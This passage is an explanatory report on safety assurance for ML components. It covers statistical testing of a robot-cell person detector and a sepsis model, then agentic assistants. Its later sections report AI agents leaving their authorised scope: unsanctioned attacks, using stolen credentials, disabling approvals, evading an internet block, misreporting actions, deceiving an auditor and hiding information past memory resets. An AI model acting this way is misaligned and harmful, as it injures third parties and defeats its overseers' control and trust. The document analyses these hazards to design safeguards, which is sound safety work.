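The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If n entries contain no misses, the miss rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

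| Limit | Entries needed without a miss | Time at two entries an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 300 hours (12.5 days) |
| 5 in 10 million | 6 million | 3 million hours (342 years) |

If the designers want to allow one miss, they need a longer test. The chance of at most one miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

which falls to 5% when np is about 4.74. For a limit of 1 in 200, that means about 950 entries instead of 600.

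The designers have to choose between these tests in advance. If they planned 600 entries and extended the test to 950 only after seeing a miss, a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit would have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.5%.

The longer test is less likely to fail a good detector. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 has one-fifth of the allowed miss rate, but it has a 45% chance of failing the 600-entry test by missing at least one person. With 950 entries and one permitted miss, that chance drops to about 25%.

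### Where testing runs out

The 95% describes how the test treats a detector at the limit. It isn't the probability that this particular detector is good enough, which also depends on what the designers knew beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should expect from software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

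t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 300 hours without a miss, there is an even chance of a miss in the next 300. Likewise, an observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

Prior knowledge could shorten the test, but it would have to be very strong. In one example, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only a thousand hours. The observer would have to hold nearly that belief before the test, so the test would add very little.

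A supplier's track record doesn't help much either. If all n of its previous products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the next one will meet its targets with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because no two projects are quite alike.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion for aircraft. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for over a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one. They use the word "ultrareliability" only for rates below 10⁻⁷ failures an hour. The person detector's limit of 10⁻⁶ is only "moderate" on their scale,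 but showing that the detector meets it still requires 342 years of testing in one cell.

They make an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. Such a system can fail on a larger share of its inputs and still meet a given failure rate per hour, so it needs fewer tests. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their aircraft example needs 1.14 million years of testing at ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years at one input a day.

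The person detector might qualify if the designers count entries as inputs. Replaying 6 million entries of ten seconds each would take one computer almost two years, or 100 computers a week. But the designers would need 6 million different, realistic entries, and the cell produces only 17,520 a year.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but also notes that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very hard.

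Adding the light curtain reduces the test from 6 million entries to 600, provided the curtain and the detector fail independently. As calculated earlier, the cell would exceed its target if 1 in 10,000 of the detector's misses had a cause that also made the curtain fail. To rule out that rate by testing, the designers would have to observe about 30,000 misses and find that the curtain worked each time. At one miss in 200 entries, this would take 6 million entries, the same number as without the curtain.

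Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in programs written by separate teams to back each other up. These programs tend to fail together because some inputs are difficult for any program. The cell's designers therefore need a physical reason to expect independence, such as a rule that the arm stands still whenever the curtain is muted.

### What counts as one test

The designers should count entries rather than images. The cameras can take 600 images of one technician in 50 seconds, but together those images amount to little more than one test.

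Entries can depend on each other too. Suppose 20 technicians each walk in 30 times, and the detector misses nobody. If a miss depends mainly on who is walking in, perhaps because of their clothing or height, the designers have only about 20 independent tests. The zero-failure rule then supports a limit of roughly 1 in 7, instead of the 1 in 200 it would support if all 600 entries were independent.

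Rare situations need their own tests. If one entry in 20 happens at dusk, only 30 of the 600 entries do. Even if the detector misses none of them, it could still be missing almost 1 person in 10 at dusk. To show a rate below 1 in 200 at dusk, the designers need 600 dusk entries. Waiting for them would take 250 days, so it would be quicker to ask technicians to walk in at dusk. Dusk entries would then make up a much larger share of the test than of normal work, and the designers would have to correct for that when calculating the overall rate.

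To make this correction, they need an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. In the earlier example, the detector missed 1% of people at dusk and 0.05% of the rest. The overall miss rate depends on the mix:

| Share of entries in dim light | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0975% |
| 30%, after the factory adds a night shift | 0.335% |

The miss rate more than triples although the detector is the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure for any software applies only to a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another. The conversion is easy in this example because the designers know the miss rate for each kind of light, but they couldn't do it from the average alone.

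### Dividing the inputs into small regions

Dong and colleagues apply this weighting on a much finer scale. Their method estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next input wrong:

1. Divide all possible inputs into small regions, each so small that every input in it should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often real use will produce an input from each region.
3. Sample slightly altered inputs within each region and measure the share that the model gets wrong.
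4. Multiply each region's error rate by its expected use and add up the results.

A version with three large regions shows how the sum works. The figures are invented:

| Situation | Share of entries | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, good light | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Upright, dim light | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Crouching | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.38% |

Crouching technicians account for 1% of entries but more than half of the misses. The total miss rate is within the limit of 0.5%. If crouching technicians made up 2% of entries, and upright ones in good light made up correspondingly less, the total would be 0.58%, above the limit. Whether the total is within the limit can therefore depend on how accurately the designers estimate how common a rare situation is.

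Dong and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial datasets of points in a square, which they could divide completely into 62,500 or 250,000 regions.

| Dataset | Error rate on test points | Average over regions, unweighted | Weighted by expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

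In the running example, weighting raises the estimate by almost two thirds because real use produces many points near the boundary between the two classes, where the model makes most of its mistakes.

The gap between the estimates and the ordinary test errors is harder to accept. If the test points reflect real use, their error rate already measures what the method is supposed to estimate, yet for the sparse data it is almost ten times the estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely alter the answer. Another possible reason is that most regions contain no labelled data. In those regions, the method takes the model's own majority answer as correct, so a region that the model gets entirely wrong counts as free of errors.

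The published upper bounds may also be too low. The bound for the running example is 0.49%, practically the same as the estimate. This bound is consistent with the published variance only if the variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance as labelled, Dong and colleagues' formula gives a bound of about 0.9%.

The method rests on seven assumptions:

- Inputs with different correct labels are at least a certain distance apart, and the data are sufficient to estimate this distance.
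- The collected data represent real use.
- All inputs in a small enough region share one correct label.
- The model does better than random guessing in every region.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each region.
- The estimates of error and of use are independent of each other.
- For images, most of the uncertainty comes from checking only a sample of the regions.

Dong and colleagues admit that several of these assumptions may fail. Developers often collect equal numbers of images of each kind, which doesn't represent real use, and independence is hard to justify. The assumption about guessing matters most for the person detector. If the detector mistakes nearly every crouching technician for a trolley, it does worse than guessing in the region where a miss is most likely.

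Images have too many regions to check them all, so Dong and colleagues compressed each image to a few numbers, estimated the expected use from these, and checked a random sample of regions. They tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs.

Dong and colleagues also compared normal training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images. For the photographs, adversarial training almost doubled the ordinary test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%, but lowered the estimated probability of an error in use. For the ground vehicle, it reduced average precision, a measure of how well the model finds the signs, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss of accuracy can cancel out the benefit. Developers who looked only at test error, or only at robustness, could choose the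 wrong model.

The method covers classification but not position errors, delays or tracking. For the person detector, the designers could use it to help estimate how often the network misses someone, but they would need a separate test for late stop signals. The estimate is most useful for finding the situations that contribute most to the risk. It depends on so many assumptions that it is weaker evidence than 600 real entries without a miss.

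### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Hospitals have learned how much a model's performance in real use can differ from its performance on the developer's data. In 2018, the American health-records company Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

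Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than the figure Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that, in this study, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its warnings were correct.

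Epic's calculation may have been correct. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas his team used a clinical definition. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions to predict sepsis, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already begun treatment. A model can predict billing codes well and still be of little use to a doctor who needs an early warning. For other hospitals, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

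Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital trains it on local data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. For comparison, they set the warning threshold in each health system so that the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis.

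| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the results were close to Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86, and better than the first version's, which ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the same health systems. But no single threshold would have suited all four systems. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases.

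The last row of the table matters as much as the AUC. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. In Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model detected about 42% of cases there rather than 60%. A factory would make a similar mistake if technicians also walked in before the cameras had warmed up, but it tested the person detector only afterwards.

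The results also differed greatly depending on whether scores or patients were counted. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold, whereas 13% to 26% of flagged patients were flagged correctly. Nurses who respond to every alert experience the lower rate.

Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations were using the better second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

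### Monitoring the detector in use

A test describes the detector and the cell at the time of the test. Afterwards, the lenses get dirty, the factory buys new work clothes and the seasons change, so the designers need to keep measuring.

The light curtain registers almost everyone who walks in, so the designers can record a probable miss whenever the curtain registers an entry that the detector doesn't report. Suppose they count these over 1,000 entries, which takes about three weeks, and set two thresholds. At 5 misses they investigate, and at 10 they stop relying on the detector and operate the cell only with its door locked.

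| True miss rate | Expected misses | Chance of at least 5 | Chance of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.4% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 200 (the limit) | 5 | 56% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 97% | 54% |

With the lower threshold, the designers would rarely investigate a good detector and would almost always notice one twice as bad as the limit. The higher threshold is less reliable, because a detector at twice the limit would reach it only about half the time. The designers could lower the higher threshold to 8, but would then shut down a detector exactly at the limit 13% of the time.

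Counting misses is too slow to catch sudden faults, such as a camera being knocked out of position. For these, the designers need a direct check, like comparing the camera image with marks on the floor before each shift. The count also leaves out the most dangerous misses, because neither device registers anything when someone follows a tall pallet into the cell. To find such cases, the designers would have to review a sample of video.

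They can also monitor the inputs, which doesn't require knowing which outputs were wrong. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the operational profile during use and adding software that detects sudden changes in it. The designers can use the weighted sum to set an alarm threshold. With the miss rates from the dusk example, the detector's overall miss rate reaches 1 in 200 when 47% of entries happen in dim light. An alarm at 30% would give them time to install better lamps. This calculation assumes that the miss rate in each kind of light stays the same, so they should count misses as well.

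Using a model can also distort the data people use to judge it. Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study that an alert may prompt doctors to order blood cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis they used. More flagged patients could then count as having sepsis, making the model look more accurate than it was. They found no significant change in the number of sepsis cases after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely, but they say the problem has no standard solution. In the robot cell, technicians might learn to wave at the cameras before walking in. The recorded miss rate would then fall, but visitors who didn't wave would be in as much danger as before.

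### When a changed model needs a new test

Suppose the detector misses a crouching technician, and the developers add similar images to the training data and retrain it. It now detects the technician, but retraining may have changed its response to everyone else. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem for ordinary programs, where a bad repair can make the software less reliable, with no upper limit on the damage. They think only a long run without a failure can give confidence in the repair. Retraining calls for at least as much caution because it changes the network's weights.

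How much of the earlier evidence survives depends on the change:

| Change | What the designers can reuse | What they need to test |
|---|---|---|
| More entries in dim light | Miss rates for each kind of light | Nothing new, if the recalculated total is within the limit |
| New work clothes | Results for the old clothes | Entries in the new clothes |
| Different confidence threshold | Recorded confidence scores from the old test | New entries, if they chose the threshold using that test |
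| Retrained network | Recordings, to look for new errors | 600 new entries without a miss |

The recordings can't replace new entries after retraining, because the developers may have used some of them to improve the network. They are still useful for a first comparison. If the new version misses anyone whom the old one detected, the developers know before installing it that retraining has done some damage.

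A safe way to collect the new entries is to run the retrained detector silently, with access to the cameras but no control over the arm, while the old detector still protects people. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently at the same time, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. In the robot cell, a silent test of 600 entries would take 12.5 days.

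Frequent retraining therefore limits the reliability that developers can claim for a detector. If they retrain it every month, each version handles about 1,440 entries in one cell. Even with no misses, that supports a limit of only 1 miss in 480 entries. This is enough for a detector used with an independent light curtain, but about 4,000 times too weak for one working alone. Combining data from 100 cells would tighten the limit to 1 in 48,000, provided the cells were similar enough to count as one environment. That assumption can be risky, as one of the four health systems needed a threshold more than twice as high as another's.

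## What changes when the component is a language model or an agent?

The person detector does one task, and its output can be wrong in only a few ways. A language model, a network trained to continue text, can answer questions on almost any subject. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a function that changes a machine's settings, and letting it choose one action after another until the task is finished.

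Suppose the factory adds an assistant to the robot cell. At first it only answers questions from staff, but later the factory also lets it change settings.

### Broad requirements, varying outputs and unlisted actions

The assistant's requirement is hard to write down. "Answer questions correctly" doesn't specify what an answer must contain. If a technician asks how to free a jammed part, the assistant might explain how to open the gripper but leave out that the technician has to lock the arm's power switch first. That omission would make the answer dangerous even if every sentence in it were true. For dangerous subjects, the designers can be stricter, for example by requiring the assistant to show the approved instructions word for word. For other subjects, they may notice a missing requirement only after a bad answer.

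A language model's answers also vary, because it usually picks each word partly at random. The same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. The designers would need 600 good answers to one question, by the zero-failure rule, to show that fewer than 1 in 200 are bad. Testing 50 questions in four wordings each would therefore take 120,000 answers. One computer could produce them in a week at five seconds per answer, but a person would have to mark them.

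Developers can turn off a language model's randomness, but the model will then repeat any wrong answer each time it gets the same prompt. A small change in the prompt's wording can still change the answer. For an agent, errors also accumulate over a task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 20-step task has about an 18% chance of at least one error.

The third difficulty is that an agent can do things its designers never listed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave several agents a cyber security challenge and ran it 122 times. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. A list of wrong solutions to the challenge would not have included any of these actions.

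### How the grade follows the permissions

TR 5469's usage levels can be applied to the assistant. The grades below are an illustration, not part of the report itself.

| What the assistant may do | Worst likely result of an error | Usage level |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about orders and spare parts | A wasted trip to the storeroom | D |
| Explain how to clear a blockage | A technician enters without locking the arm and relies on the detector | C |
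| Suggest a speed for a technician to enter, below a fixed limit | Lost production, more entries | C |
| Change the speed itself, below a fixed limit | Lost production, more entries | C |
| Change the limit | The arm reaches someone before it stops | A1, with PL d |

The model is the same in every row. Suppose it makes one change an hour and gets 1 in 1,000 badly wrong. If it may change only the speed, the fixed limit blocks a dangerous value. If it may also change the limit, it could allow a closing speed of 3.6 metres per second, which leaves the cell no margin. With people entering the cell twice an hour, somebody would soon walk in. The rate of dangerous failures would be about one in 1,000 hours, which is 1,000 times what PL d allows.

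Nobody can check a language model's weights one by one, so the assistant is in technology class II at best and quite possibly class III, which has no accepted route at level C or above. The designers would therefore want to move it to level D. They could have ordinary software display the approved instructions whenever someone asks about entering the cell, and use the entry counter from the earlier example to stop bad settings from causing extra visits.

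A new permission can change the grade without any change to the model. Someone in the factory could move the assistant from D to A1 by ticking a box in a settings menu, so a new permission should trigger a new assessment, just as retraining does.

An agent may also be able to do more than its settings menu suggests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, describes cases that OpenAI flagged when it tested its model GPT-6 Astra on simulated tasks. In one, the model extracted a service's login credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it switched off the approval of individual actions and then scheduled an automation. The assistant's grade should therefore depend on everything it could reach from its computer, including any passwords stored there. If the limit on the arm's speed is only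 a value in a file that the assistant can open, the last row of the table applies.

### Listing deviations by action

The designers can list the assistant's tools and work out how each could be misused, even though they can't list every bad sentence it might write. The following table, also an illustration, covers the assistant's actions in the same way that the HAZOP table covered the person detector.

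| Deviation | Example in the robot cell | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Restarts the arm to clear an error message | Allow restarts only by a button outside the cell |
| Wrong target | Changes the speed of the arm in the next cell | Give the assistant access to one cell only |
| Action without approval | Raises the speed when a technician only asked how fast the arm could go | Require a key press for each change |
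| Action outside its scope | Makes the person detector less sensitive to prevent false alarms | Keep the detector's settings on a separate computer |
| Failure to stop | Continues a series of test movements after a technician cancels it | Cut the power to the arm independently of the assistant |
| False report | Reports that it has restored the old speed when it hasn't | Display the speed from the drive itself |

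With eight tools and six deviations, the team can consider all 48 combinations in an afternoon. The list works only if each tool is narrow. A tool that sets the speed to a value between two limits can go wrong in a few ways. A tool that runs any command on the computer can do almost anything, so the team could never complete its row for "outside its scope". Replacing a broad tool with several narrow ones makes the analysis easier and the assistant safer.

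OpenAI already describes some failures this way. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and bypassed controls as examples of potentially destructive actions.

"Failure to stop" includes failures by the people and software that are supposed to stop the agent. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That response may be fast enough for some office tasks. In the robot cell, the detector's report can be at most 0.2 seconds late, so the stop function can't depend on a person reading an alert.

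### Grading actions by reversibility and reach

Some of these deviations are easy to put right and others are not. One way to rank them is to consider whether someone can undo the action in time and how far its effects spread. Again as an illustration:

| | Affects one cell | Affects other cells or people outside the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Sets a speed that is too low: record it | Orders 500 parts that the supplier can still cancel: ask a person first |
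| Irreversible | Deletes the cell's calibration data: ask a person first and keep a copy | Sends a customer's drawings to a stranger: don't give the assistant this ability |

Injuries don't fit into this grid. A crushed hand affects one person in one cell, but asking for approval isn't enough protection against it. If an action could injure someone, the designers need a safety function with the required performance level, no matter who approves it.

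Reversibility also depends on time. A technician can correct a dangerous speed in seconds, but only after noticing it. At two entries an hour, the next person may walk in before then and suffer an injury that can't be reversed.

Published schemes for agents tend to count unsafe actions. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) judges a standalone language model by its outputs but an agent by its whole sequence of actions. It rates systems from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions, including safety, human oversight and robustness, which covers consistency when a test is repeated. Two limits override the normal ratings. An agent's safety rating is 0 if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, and its oversight rating can't exceed 1 if it asks for confirmation in fewer than 80% of the cases where it should.

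The overrides are useful because they prevent a good average from hiding a serious fault, but their limits would be far too lax for the robot cell. An assistant with 19% unsafe actions would not trigger the first override, and one that skipped every fifth confirmation would not trigger the second. Raza and colleagues exclude robots and real-time control from their framework and say that it still needs testing in practice.

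### A control-loop analysis of a research agent

A list of single actions can miss dangers that arise from interactions between the agent, its monitors and the people in charge. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) looks for such dangers with STPA, the method that searches for commands that are unsafe in their context.

The system is an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent can read and change the company's code and browse the web, but nobody knows whether it can be trusted. The loss to prevent is the agent stealing secret code. A weaker, trusted model and a second copy of the agent check its work, and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious. A team of developers can shut everything down.

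Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement, meaning a structured argument that it is acceptably safe. Mylius started from their scenario, chose one of 18 hazards and followed four unsafe control actions back to possible causes:

- The developers notice an attempted theft but delay the shutdown, because an important project is due and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
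- A bug leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, and nothing checks that the reset worked.
- The agent persuades the auditor that a malicious piece of work is harmless. The same auditor always checks its work, and nobody reviews the auditor's decisions.
- The agent makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit and uses them to carry information past a memory reset.

In the last case, each change is permitted on its own, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might approve them all. The robot cell's assistant could do something similar with its maintenance log if the optimiser also read the log when choosing paths.

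Mylius concludes that a safety case that addressed such causes would give more assurance. But the comparison is a weak test of the method, because Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive, and a second careful reading might have added some of the same points. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could find them. The analysis also covers a hypothetical company, omits protections that a real one might have, such as data-loss prevention, and gives no probabilities.

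As a next step, Mylius proposes a trial inside an AI company, in which one or two people would analyse one threat and compare their list with the company's existing one. A pilot at Google, which Mylius cites, gives some reason to expect a result. Two engineers spent five months part-time on an STPA of Google's services and found defects behind at least four major incidents. However, those were ordinary software services, with no agent that might try to persuade its auditor.

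### How often do agents leave their scope?

Most of the figures on scope deviations come from 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test that AISI ran before the model's release. AISI gave the model a cyber security evaluation to complete and used other language models to simulate everything it interacted with, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

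The attacks in question were supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software that the victims use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each OpenAI model completed one outside the permitted scope:

| Model | Runs with a complete attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
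| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI then tightened the instructions to permit work only on a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so vague wording can't explain all of the deviations.

The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. For the robot cell, this is a reason not to let the assistant interpret approvals. A technician should press a key to approve the change, and ordinary software should block it until then.

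OpenAI's own test seems to contradict these results, but it used different tasks from AISI's, so both can be right. OpenAI measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If both tests are right, the 0% shows only that OpenAI fixed the behaviour in situations like those it tested. A buyer who saw only that figure would have badly misjudged how the model behaves in AISI's scenarios.

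The result of a larger simulation lies between the two. According to Socket, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is about one flag in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, an assistant handling 100 tasks a day would get a serious flag about every 16 days.

These rates don't measure the chance of an attack in ordinary use. AISI based its scenarios on earlier incidents, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The classifiers were off, so the 29.2% is closer to a demand rate for the safeguards, or how often they would have to stop an attack. If, for illustration, they missed 1 attack in 100, about 0.3% of such runs would end in a complete attack. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra would make complete attacks 4.6 times as frequent, even with equally good safeguards.

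The safeguards may become less effective. OpenAI acknowledges that models of the Astra class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though the evidence comes mainly from tests in which it told the models to try. AISI likewise warns that monitoring and sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment) could become less reliable as models improve. Greater ability would then be a common cause of more attempts and weaker protection against them.

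### Scope as a reason not to release a model

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the model's planned October release after internal tests found that it sometimes went beyond the scope of its authorised task without checking back, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The model also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

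Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. Mint explains that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a difficult task. Customers want an agent to persist, except when the only way to finish the task is one that nobody has authorised. In the robot cell, a persistent assistant asked to end the false alarms might keep trying until it reached the detector's sensitivity setting.

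The decision shows that a developer can treat scope as a condition for release, separate from the model's capability. But Rai gives no rate or threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or apply the same standard to another model.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model's documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. Following directions is different from staying within permissions, and Bloomberg gives no test result for the latter. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. At least for the training runs, OpenAI limited what a deviation could affect instead of relying on the models to deviate less often.

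### Broadly usable systems under European law

Permissions also matter in European law. An assistant that can change the arm's speed limit could count as a safety component because its failure could endanger people. A general assistant could also become high-risk if its provider advertises it for a high-risk use.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI cover systems that providers present as broadly applicable. Unless the provider consistently limits the uses or excludes high-risk ones, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding such uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the examples or marketing promote them. The law firm William Fry warns providers of general-purpose systems and office assistants that exclusions in a contract will not protect them unless they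 also limit those uses in practice.

Suppose a company advertises the cell's assistant as help "for every task in your factory". A manager could ask it to rank technicians by how quickly they clear blockages, which is one of the sensitive uses on the Act's list. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that classification doesn't depend on actual use, so the assistant could then be high-risk even in a factory that uses it only to find spare parts. The draft extends its rule about combined modules to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so the provider couldn't avoid the high-risk class by dividing the ranking among several agents.

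There are good arguments against this approach. The AI Act separates a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the draft blurs this distinction by using foreseeability to decide what the provider intended. The rule that a buyer who changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties also depends on some general-purpose systems not being high-risk to begin with, and it would rarely apply if most of them were. In practice, the maker of a general assistant can't test it properly for recruitment, credit scoring and gas networks all at once, while a buyer knows which of these it needs.

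The Commission's position is strongest where a provider advertises a sensitive use and disclaims it in the small print. Providers can avoid it by stating clear limits and keeping to them everywhere, and the rule on new purposes still applies to buyers who ignore those limits. The position is weaker where a use is merely feasible, since a capable language model can attempt almost anything on the list. The wording may still change before the final version, which the Commission has promised by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company.

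The provider of the cell's assistant could state in its contract, instructions and advertising that the assistant must not be used to assess staff, and could deny it access to personnel files and the detector's recordings. The written limits would address the Commission's test, and the lack of access would make the ranking much harder to produce.
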